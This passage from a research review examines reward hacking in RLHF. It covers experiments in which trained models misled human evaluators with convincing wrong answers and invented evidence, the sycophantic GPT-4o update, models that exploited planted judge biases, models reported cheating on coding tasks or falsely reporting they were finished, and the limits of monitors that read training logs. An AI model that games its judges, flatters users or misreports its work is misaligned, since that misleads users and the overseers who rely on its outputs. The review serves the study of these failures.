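$$\text{extra wrong answers accepted} = \frac{\text{rise in errors} + \text{rise in approval}}{2}$$

For programming this gives (14.4 + 14.3) / 2, or about 14.4 points, which is the whole rise in errors. Evaluators accepted more wrong programs but accepted correct ones about as often as before. The comments and author labels in the code experiments mostly changed how readily LLM judges accepted any code, correct or not, whereas these evaluators became worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones. With the task-specific reading model, accepted wrong answers account for 10.8 points of the 15.6-point rise in errors, and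 rejected correct answers account for the other 4.8.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, which also rules out a few gullible people as the cause. The programming result is the least certain statistically (*p* = 0.049) because it rests on only ten people.

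After training, the models' wrong answers to reading questions came with more coherent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote.

### Training on correctness instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues used the same kind of training but rewarded true correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every test. When tested on 160 of the original 250 questions per task, the models were correct more often, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often than after the ordinary training. This suggests that the problem came from the gap between the ordinary reward and correctness.

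The programming control is more convincing than the reading control because its two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. Evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program was right. In the reading control, the reward ignored the argument, so it didn't train the model to argue well. Evaluators often found the model's arguments unconvincing and answered "not sure", which the researchers counted as a rejection. Worse arguments can therefore reduce the number of wrong answers accepted, which may explain part of the improvement. A fairer comparison would use a reward that assessed both the answer and the argument accurately.

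The control can't show which features of the outputs misled people, because several changed at once. The programming reward, for example, never measured readability, yet the programs became harder to read. Evaluators may have accepted wrong programs because they couldn't follow the code, because the programs passed their tests, or for both reasons. The researchers could have tidied up those programs without changing what they did and shown them to new evaluators. If the new evaluators had accepted them just as often, readability wouldn't have mattered. Experiments with a known, planted bias avoid this problem because researchers choose the feature in advance.

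Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from their trained model's internal activity, but their detector did little better than guessing. A similar detector had recognised flawed code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993, in a model that earlier researchers trained to write such code when it saw a trigger. The results may differ because a model trained to sabotage code on cue probably has to represent the difference between good and sabotaged code, whereas a model trained on two easy tests may contain no sign that its program is wrong.

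### A flaw in the reading experiment

The main criticism is that the models saw too little of the passages during training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage when it scored answers. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The policy therefore had little chance to become more accurate, and the reward models could not check whether it did.

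In Chandna and colleagues' runs with the original code, each trained policy chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A policy that does this will be right about half the time, however much training it gets. Wen and colleagues' starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance. They note that reward hacking had already disappeared with the cut passages, but they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition excludes a policy that gains reward without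 getting better at the task, its accuracy staying near chance.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since real evaluators can't check a long article in a short time either. This fairly describes their evaluators, who would have needed about 15 minutes to read a whole passage. Unlike the reward models, though, the evaluators could search the passage for a quotation. The published paper also presents the setup as standard practice and doesn't mention the missing text.

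The criticism doesn't dispute that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training, but it changes how to interpret the reading experiment. When a policy can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise one, training improves the policy's argument instead. This may well happen on questions that are too hard for both, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect on questions a model could answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the reading experiment measured how often models act on it.

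Wen and colleagues report that correctness improved when they rewarded correct answers, which doesn't fit the criticism neatly. If that control used the same shortened passages, the policy must have used information in them or in the wording of the options.

The programming experiment has milder faults. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense solutions that were hard to read. But the reward came from running each program, and Chandna and colleagues did not re-run this setting or repeat any of the human evaluation. This experiment is therefore the better evidence that training can make people's verdicts less accurate, even though it had only ten evaluators.

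### How closely the setup resembles real training

The time limits applied only when evaluators judged the finished models. The task-specific reward model was trained on data from people who had no time limit, so the experiment doesn't show that rushed training data caused the problem. Limits of three and ten minutes aren't unusually strict. Wen and colleagues point out that much public feedback comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on a comparison. Careful professional reviewers might take longer and catch more errors, but the experiment didn't vary the time, so it can't show how quickly errors would fall as time increased.

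The rewards were only partly realistic. Chatbot Arena votes are real preference data, but a developer would normally show the reward model the text that a question is about. Rewarding two easy tests resembles the realistic mistake of training with too few tests, but developers who have the full set would normally use it. Both models had 7 billion parameters and are weak by today's standards. The programming evaluators worked without AI help because the website stopped them from copying code into a chatbot. A reviewer today could ask another model to look for errors, and that model might catch many of them or add its own biases.

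### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval also contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

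OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

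A simple calculation shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and the thumbs signal adds 2. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers an answer's score by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If that weight falls to 60%, flattery raises the score by 0.2 points (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1), even though neither signal's score for flattery has changed. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

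The checks before release missed the problem partly because one of them relied on the same kind of approval as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new model, but users who reward flattery in training will probably reward it in a test like this too. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when such tests look good.

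This case is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be. The update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with and without the thumbs signal. Users also weren't checking answers against a key, and someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may be sincerely reporting enjoyment. The case shows that approval can rise while a model gets worse by its developer's own standards. But the fault was easy to see once many people used the model, and OpenAI recognised it within days.

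### Errors that nobody can count

Wen and colleagues had an answer key, so they could count the mistakes their evaluators missed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of AISI consider what happens without an answer key. They discuss a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the safety research for the next generation of AI. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything.

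Some of this work is easy to check, such as whether an experiment's code runs. Other parts are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in real use. If developers train agents on human verdicts about such tasks, the agents will learn to produce work that looks correct to people, and the remaining errors will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also produce more work than human researchers, make different kinds of mistakes, and use arguments that people can't follow.

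Combining many results is another such task. Suppose someone initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies each report a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten rest on one assumption and would be wrong together, they provide little more evidence than a single study, and the odds are about 3 to 1. An assessment that treats them as independent could therefore be far too confident even if every study is sound by its own standards. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions.

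In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on this, because an over-optimistic assessment may come to light only when a dangerous model is released. Their direct evidence is limited, since people caught the errors they cite, in which current models cheated on impossible coding tasks or falsely reported finishing them. The programming experiment supports one step of the argument, since the errors that remained after training were harder for people to find.

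In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Jiaxin Wen (who had led the 2024 experiment) and Kirchner avoid the problem by choosing tasks where they can test a fix with a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known faults, including sycophancy and deception. For each fault, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

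This shows that agents can do useful safety research where good measurements exist. It doesn't address the argument about tasks that lack them, and people still have to judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing. The agents' success depended on that choice, because methods developed against a single benchmark didn't carry over to others. Some of the benchmarks also use LLM judges to grade free-form answers, and the judges' biases could affect the scores.

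In *Alignment is not solved*, alignment researcher Jan Leike suggested that automating safety research may not require solving the hardest fuzzy tasks first. He also reported little progress on these tasks, even though his team's scalable oversight work focused on them for much of 2025.

Knowing that AI-written research contains hidden errors may not be enough to protect reviewers from false confidence. They might trust all of it less, which would lead more to wasted effort than to false confidence. But for this to help, they would have to judge how much to discount the research. Wen and colleagues' evaluators knew that an answer might be wrong, had passed a screening for blind agreement and earned more for correct verdicts. They still accepted 65–70% of the trained model's wrong answers to the reading questions.

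## Training against judges with a known, planted bias

Wen and colleagues' experiment couldn't show which feature of the answers misled people. When researchers plant a bias in a judge, they know what the judge wrongly rewards and can see whether and when a policy starts to exploit the bias. They can also test whether a bias measured before training predicts reward hacking.

### Consistent errors and noise

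A judge's score for an answer can be written as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias depends on features of the answer and stays the same from one judgment to the next, while the noise is redrawn each time and averages zero. Suppose the noise typically moves a score by 1 point, and the judge adds 0.1 points for a certain feature. That bonus would be impossible to see in a single comparison. But if the judge scores 10,000 answers with the feature and 10,000 without it, chance typically moves the difference between the two averages by only about 0.014 points, so the bonus is easy to detect. A short training run can easily include that many judgments.

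The same reasoning applies to verifiers, which are judges or programs that mark an answer simply as right or wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones at random. Correct answers still earn 0.8 points on average and wrong ones 0.2, so training still favours correct answers. The gap between the two averages is

$$J = 1 - \text{share of wrong answers accepted} - \text{share of correct answers rejected}$$

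Here *J* is 0.6. Random errors slow learning as *J* shrinks, but they don't reverse its direction until *J* falls below zero.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In an experiment they cite, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. One model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. But a Llama model collapsed in the same experiment when only 30% of rewards were reversed, and random errors can lower final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed.

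A consistent error also does little harm if the policy can't learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where incomplete software tests accepted some wrong programs. This made the training reward about 8 points too high, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made a verifier for arithmetic problems reject some correct answers or accept some wrong ones. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a rule that rejected correct answers written in English, because one of the models learned to answer in Chinese. Rules that accepted wrong answers did more damage, and the amount depended on the trigger. When the verifier accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier.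 When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy had learned to write Python-like code that it couldn't run, followed by a made-up result, rather than just insert the word.

The difference between these two words came partly from how each related to good answers before training. A model can open with "Certainly" and then solve the problem properly, but writing pretend code interferes with solving it. Across many three-token triggers, Egashira and colleagues found that common triggers led to collapse when associated with wrong answers and to a plateau when associated with correct ones. Rare triggers associated with wrong answers tended to fade.

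They also found that a verifier with a lower error rate can lead to worse training results. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right number, above or below. Another accepted only those on one side. The second verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the policy towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

Searches of this kind can also exploit faults in the software around a judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that rewrote an LLM judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole list of criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned no ratings, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected this version.

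### How far training can amplify a bonus

In RLHF, a number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If training finds the best possible balance between this penalty and the average reward, there is an exact formula for the resulting policy:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\text{reward}(y)/\beta}$$

The trained policy's probability of writing an answer *y* is the starting policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. The reward in the formula is the answer's average score, so noise that averages zero cancels out and bias remains.

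Suppose a feature appears in 10% of the starting policy's answers, earns a bonus of 0.5 and is otherwise unrelated to reward. Training multiplies the odds of the feature by a fixed amount:

$$\frac{p_{\text{trained}}}{1 - p_{\text{trained}}} = \frac{p_{\text{start}}}{1 - p_{\text{start}}} \times e^{0.5/\beta}$$

The starting odds are 1 to 9. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is *e*, or about 2.7, and the share of answers with the feature rises to about 23%. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 148, and the share rises to about 94%. The judge's bias is the same in both cases. The next table adds a rarer feature and a feature that also lowers the quality part of the score by 0.3.

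| Feature | Share at the start | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.5 | 10% | 23% | 94% |
| Bonus of 0.5, rare | 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |
| Bonus of 0.5, quality loss of 0.3 | 10% | 14% | 45% |

Someone who measured only the bonus would give all three features the same warning.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula to work out when training makes a behaviour more common. Under weak pressure, the behaviour spreads if answers that show it have a higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose answers without flattery all score 0, while 99% of flattering answers score −0.5 and 1% score +1. Flattering answers score lower on average, and at β = 1 their share falls from 10% to about 7%. Under the stronger pressure of β = 0.2, their share rises to about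 15% despite the lower average, because of the rare high scores.

Best-of-*n* selection has a similar effect without any training. If the bonus outweighs every other difference between answers, the answer selected from 16 will have the feature 81% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 16 has it.

The formula describes an ideal end point, but real training usually stops earlier, and a policy can't learn from a bonus for something it never writes. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting when exploitation will begin.

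### Eight runs with a planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to study that timing. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two datasets. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench contains medical questions. In each run, one LLM judge gave an answer a clean score for meeting the task's written criteria. A second judge checked for a single feature and added 0.5 if it was present:

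$$\text{biased score} = \text{clean score} + 0.5 \times \text{feature present (1 or 0)}$$

The researchers trained the policy on the biased score alone but tracked both scores. They planted four biases, one at a time, in each dataset. The lexical bias rewarded certain words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct. The tone bias rewarded blessings and other warm closing phrases. The format bias rewarded a fixed structure, such as exactly three sections. The self-praise bias rewarded answers that included praise for how well they met the user's needs.

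Wang and colleagues dated the start of reward hacking by requiring two signals at once, each smoothed over five training steps. The average gap between the biased and clean scores had to reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers receive it. The feature also had to appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the answers with a biased score of 0.99 or more. Each of the twelve combinations of thresholds gives a start step. The onset is the most common of these steps, and the range runs from the earliest to the latest.

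The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct, perhaps because blessings are rare in that kind of task, and the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because rigid three-part structures are rare there.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
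| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The last column gives HealthBench scores for the models trained on HealthBench, and scores on IFBench, another test of following instructions, for those trained on VerInstruct. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. Training without a planted bias raised these scores to 47.4 and 33.3. All six exploited runs scored lower than the corresponding run without a planted bias, and four scored lower than the model did before training.

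Not every benchmark showed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praise model trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same patterns. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have preferred the self-praise model, even though it had the worst IFBench score.

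### What predicted an early start

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how closely each feature went with good answers early in training. They looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. Then they calculated an odds ratio:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature among successful answers}}{\text{odds of the feature among failed answers}}$$

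If the feature appears in 20% of successful answers and 30% of failed ones, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the odds ratio is 0.58. A ratio of 1 means the feature and success are unrelated.

The self-praise runs had the lowest odds ratios and the latest onsets. This makes sense because the reward includes the clean score. As the policy learns to write good answers, features that often appear in them become more common, and the bonus adds to that growth. When a feature appears mostly in bad answers, the clean score pushes it down while the bonus pushes it up.

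The self-praise models also had the lowest benchmark scores on both datasets, even though they started exploiting the bias last, so a late onset doesn't mean a bias is harmless. The low scores fit the finding by Egashira and colleagues that triggers associated with wrong answers did the most damage.

The evidence that the odds ratio predicts onset is weak, though. Across the six runs, its rank correlation with onset is −0.83, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time. Much of the correlation also comes from the two self-praise runs.

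A repeat with other bonus sizes weakens the case further. Wang and colleagues reran the HealthBench lexical bias and the VerInstruct format bias with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both sizes the format bias had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet its onset came more than 180 steps later, so something other than the odds ratio must have delayed it. This contradicts their statement that features with lower odds ratios still took longer to discover. When they used the first 30 steps instead of 60, the format bias had the higher ratio at all three bonus sizes.

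One possible reason the format feature spread slowly after its onset, proposed by Wang and colleagues, is that it was hard to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 100% of attempts for the lexical bias, 99% for tone, 95% for self-praise and only 66% for format. With a bonus of 0.5, the format feature took 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of answers, while the HealthBench lexical feature went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. A policy that fails a third of the time when asked for a structure will earn the bonus less reliably when it tries that structure during training. But only one exploited run had a feature this difficult, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

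Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of the lexical feature from step 133 to step 70, but the format feature still took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%.

These results come from one small model, and the planted bonuses are unlike most natural biases. A bonus of 0.5 is half the range of the clean score and depends on a yes-or-no check. A real judge's preference for confident wording is probably smaller, varies by degree and overlaps with other preferences. The clean score also came from an LLM judge, which may have its own biases. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean ones by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

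### Predicting which flaw a policy finds first

A more direct test uses flaws that judges already have. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare a mathematics answer with a reference. Some of these accept worthless replies, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 such patterns. They then combined this with how often the policy wrote each pattern before training:

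$$\text{exposure} = \text{answers per step} \times \text{share with the pattern} \times \text{share of these the judge accepts}$$

Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards that a pattern receives at each step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge wrongly rewards 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and that the judge wrongly rewards 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The judge is more biased toward the second pattern, but the policy should learn the first one sooner.

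On its own, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers and didn't exploit any of them within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore added each pattern to the policy's fine-tuning data at one of three rates. This experiment changed the policy and not the judges, the reverse of CHERRL's setup.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of its two components, and recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

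Measuring the judge alone was more useful for predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. The judge's acceptance rate predicted this with an AUC of 0.937, close to the 0.974 for exposure. The judge's overall accuracy had an AUC of only 0.379, which is worse than guessing. For example, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

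Hard problems were necessary for the policy to learn to exploit the judge. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a pattern when trained on hard problems but exploited none when trained on easy ones. The opposite never happened. The training method, GRPO, explains why. The policy writes eight answers to each problem, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's spread. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that answer gets a boost of 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets 0.5. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that fools the judge may be the only one accepted and get the full boost.

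Exposure predicts only which pattern appears first. Later in several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often replaced it. The patterns are much cruder than the surface features that influence most raters. Long answers and bullet points are already common in chatbot output, so a bonus for them would have high exposure from the start, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Finding the onset in training logs

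Developers who don't know what a judge rewards by mistake can still look for signs of exploitation afterwards. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that does this by reading the log of a training run. They give it the prompts, answers, criteria and biased scores, but not the clean scores or the name of the planted bias. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how common it is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

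The better of two versions estimated the onset with an average error of 20 steps across the six exploited runs. Most of this error came from the format-bias run, where its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range of plausible onsets. In the other five runs, it was off by 4 to 16 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also raised an alarm in every run, but its average error was between 33 and 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. Two simpler monitors, which judged a few answers at fixed steps, missed three of the six runs, and showing one of them the scores didn't help.

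The agent was better at estimating when the exploitation began than at identifying what it was. In the HealthBench tone run, it put the start at step 75, only 7 steps late, but described the problem as padding with "meta-commentary". A developer who acted on that description might have corrected the wrong thing.

The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because it covered only runs in which the policy had exploited the bias. Including the two unexploited runs would have been an obvious way to check for them. The agent also worked from complete logs, so it could see how a shortcut ended up before looking for where it began. An agent watching a run in progress would have a harder task.

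Logs have a theoretical limit, because a verifier's verdicts do not show which of the accepted answers are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies verifiers that accept every correct answer and some wrong ones. Suppose such a verifier at first accepts 50% of a policy's answers, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 60%, and 30% of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 50% to 60%, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 45% to 42%, which the verdicts do not show.

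Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can tell from the training record alone, however complete it is, whether the accepted answers are correct. The record would look the same if they all were, because the verifier would have given the same verdicts and the policy would have learned the same things. The agent's success is consistent with this proof because a language model brings its own idea of a good answer, and can recognise that praising oneself doesn't improve medical advice. That outside information about correctness is only as reliable as the model that supplies it, so an agent that shared the judge's bias might see nothing wrong.

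### Groups of evaluators

Averaging several judges is another common defence, but panels of LLM judges often make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means when a system searches for answers with high scores. If *J* now stands for the number of judges, each judge's errors have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then the error of their average score has variance

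$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging four judges with independent errors (ρ = 0) cuts the variance to a quarter. With ρ = 0.5, it cuts the variance only to 62.5%, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%. Averaging can't remove the error that the judges share, and a search can exploit that error, because an answer that all the judges overrate keeps its full advantage in the average, while one that only a single judge overrates gains little.

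Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every judge adds 0.5 points for confident wording, the added points cause no disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot identify such an error, because the scores would be the same if confident answers really were 0.5 points better. Developers who send only disputed answers to a human reviewer would miss it.

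More searching makes the problem worse, though slowly. If the system picks the best of *K* answers, and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the average amount by which the judges overrate the chosen answer is at most

$$\sqrt{2 \times \text{variance of the average error} \times \ln K}$$

plus any constant error that affects all answers to the question equally. For four judges with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 1.3 points for the best of 4 answers and 2.1 for the best of 32. For a single judge choosing among 32, it is 2.6.

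Afrin and Shihab also tested five real judges on school mathematics problems, each with 32 answers from a very small model. Picking answers by the average of all five judges' scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the test questions, 2.8 percentage points more than using a single judge did on average. The average also overrated the chosen answers less. But about 37% of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 32, and averaging still failed to pick a correct answer for most of those questions. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as giving less weight to judges with correlated errors, showed no statistically significant improvement over the plain average.

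The small model solved only 3% of the problems, so these results may not hold for stronger models. They also concern choosing among finished answers. During training, a policy changes in response to the judges' scores, so the guarantee on overrating holds only if the judges' errors still meet its assumptions on the policy's new answers.

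## What happens when one bias is removed

Averaging several judges doesn't remove a bias they all share, but developers who know about the bias can try to remove it from the reward model. Most published corrections target length, and they usually make the reward model depend less on it. The policy may still not improve, because it may learn to raise its score through another surface feature instead.

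### Four kinds of correction

ODIN, a method from 2024, computes two reward scores from the same internal representation of an answer. Training makes one score correlate with length and keeps the other as unrelated to length as possible. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the other. This can also discard useful information, which may be why a design of this kind was less accurate than an ordinary reward model in Bu and colleagues' comparison.

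RRM, from 2025, adds pairs of answers to the training data. In each pair, one answer responds to the prompt and the other responds to a different prompt, and RRM always labels the off-topic answer as the loser. Off-topic answers can be just as long and well formatted, so those features don't help predict the winner of the added pairs. CROME, a causal method from the same year, uses rewritten answers to add two kinds of pairs. Some differ in a quality that should matter, such as accuracy, while others differ only in irrelevant features and count as ties.

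*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* presents FiMi-RM, which starts with an ordinary reward model, fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, and uses the curve to remove the effect of length. A curve can fit better than a straight line because 50 extra words may raise the reward of a short answer more than that of a long one.

These methods all involve training a reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit a finished one. BiasReducer changes only *w*, the weights in the final sum *w* · *h* that turns the model's representation of an answer, *h*, into a score. For each named feature, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, it learns a direction *C* in which *h* moves as the feature increases. It learns this from natural differences between answers and from rewrites that add or remove the feature. Then it reduces the weights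 along that direction:

$$w' = w - \alpha\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

For any one direction, this changes the scores just as the linear correction by Fein and colleagues does. BiasReducer adds a way to choose the edits. For each feature, it sets α to the value that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a fixed limit. For a new set of answers, it can rank the features without knowing which answers are better, using how closely each feature correlates with the reward and how much each edit would change the scores.

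The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over five reward models.

| Test | RRM-based training | BiasReducer, one edit | BiasReducer, several edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 4.2 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 4.8 | 15.7 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

Liu and colleagues produced the RRM figures by further training existing reward models with RRM's procedure, so the figures may understate RRM's best performance.

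The largest gain, 18 points on Arena-StyleConflict, only raised the reward models' average agreement with human choices from 33% to 51%, about the same as guessing. The test consists of pairs in which style conflicts with the human choice. A reward model that had merely learned to dislike style would also do well on it, so the test can't show whether a correction has gone too far.

Liu and colleagues therefore also used an edited reward model to select answers and to train two small policies. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting answers to be less padded, less sycophantic and of about the same quality. This is better evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs, although it depends on the judge. The judge didn't rate confidence, which was the problem in another experiment.

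### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports what happened when researchers penalised a policy for length. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They subtracted a penalty from each score:

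$$\text{reward} = \text{reward model's score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four different random seeds. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model must answer in its own words, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
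|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on MMLU didn't change. But the policy got more TriviaQA questions wrong while becoming more confident, and its confidence predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without the penalty had not affected confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

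The rise in confidence may come from dropping hedges. At the strongest length penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points. Reward models also tend to give hedged answers lower scores, so dropping the hedge raises the reward in two ways. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain. A small model may need to write a few related facts before it finds the right answer, and the penalty discourages this. The MMLU score may have held because choosing a letter takes few words.

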